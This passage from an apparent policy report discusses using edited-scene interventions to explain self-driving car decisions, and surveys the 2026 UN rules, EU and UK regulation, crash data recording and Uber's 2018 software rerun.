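For most users, human work is a bigger constraint than computing. If checking an edited camera scene takes five minutes, 1,000 scenes take over 80 hours, or two working weeks. An investigator can spend that long on a serious crash. A regulator who wants thousands of scenes would have to rely on structured inputs or check only a sample of the edits.

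A five-second wait might be acceptable to a passenger who asks a question, and running several deletions at once would shorten it. Nobody can check the edits before the passenger hears the answer, which is a harder problem. Deleting entries from an object list avoids bad image edits, but works only for planners that use such a list. It would be safer for the car to choose from a few sentences that engineers have tested thoroughly, and to answer "unknown" when none of them clearly applies.

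### What the law requires

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully self-driving vehicles, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls a major step. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers also need audited safety management, credible tests, continuous monitoring and a record of safety-relevant data.

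The rules are not yet in force. Countries have six months to object to the draft, which the United Nations received on 28 July (United Nations, 2026), and officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a separate agreement, whose members put such rules into effect through their own regulatory processes (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The US road safety agency, NHTSA, had asked for public comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

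The EU already has binding rules for some fully automated vehicles, including those that operate in a fixed area or on a fixed route. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk, set up a safety management system and report data from vehicles in use. They must also describe the software architecture, but this description does not explain why the system braked on a particular occasion.

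Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system for authorising self-driving vehicles and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than assign blame. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* describes a project to specify the data regulators would need to check manufacturers' safety claims.

All these rules mainly concern the safety of the whole system, not the reasons for each decision. Gajcin and Dusparic say that the EU's data protection law entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions. That right fits decisions about a person, such as refusing a loan, and probably wouldn't cover a lane change.

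Interventions could still help manufacturers meet these requirements. A safety case might claim that a car brakes for pedestrians even when its speed does not indicate danger, and tests with and without a pedestrian would provide direct evidence. The EU rules also include criteria for judging simulation results, so a manufacturer would have to show that its edited scenes are realistic enough. Because the rules assign an identification number to approved software, regulators could link each result to the version tested.

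Recorded data matters most to investigators. In 2021 slides, the UN group working on recorders listed one aim as data that can "establish the cause of any crash" (ITU, 2021). Speed, braking and system status may be enough to show what the car did, but rerunning a camera-based model also requires the images. Seven high-definition cameras recording uncompressed video at ten frames per second produce about 13 GB in 30 seconds, which is easy to store for a single event but not for a whole day's driving. Compressing the video takes far less space but changes pixels, so the investigator would have to check that the model still produces the logged plan.

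### Use by developers and investigators

Researchers at Waymo and NVIDIA have published interventions on their own models, including ChauffeurNet, PilotNet and Counterfactual VLA, but these research papers don't show whether the companies routinely run such tests on cars they sell or operate. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) mentions the explanation displays in Tesla and Waymo cars. These displays aren't evidence of routine testing either, because a car can display what it has detected without testing what affected its plan.

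There appears to be no published crash investigation in which investigators edited the scene and reran the car's own driving model. Uber did something similar during the investigation into the 2018 crash in which its test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. It ran the recorded sensor data through revised software and told the US National Transportation Safety Board that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

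That intervention changed the software and kept the recording the same. It suggests that the revised car would probably have avoided the crash. But Uber had changed several parts of the software, so this rerun alone couldn't show which change made the difference. To find that out, Uber would have had to undo the changes one at a time and rerun the same few seconds after each one.
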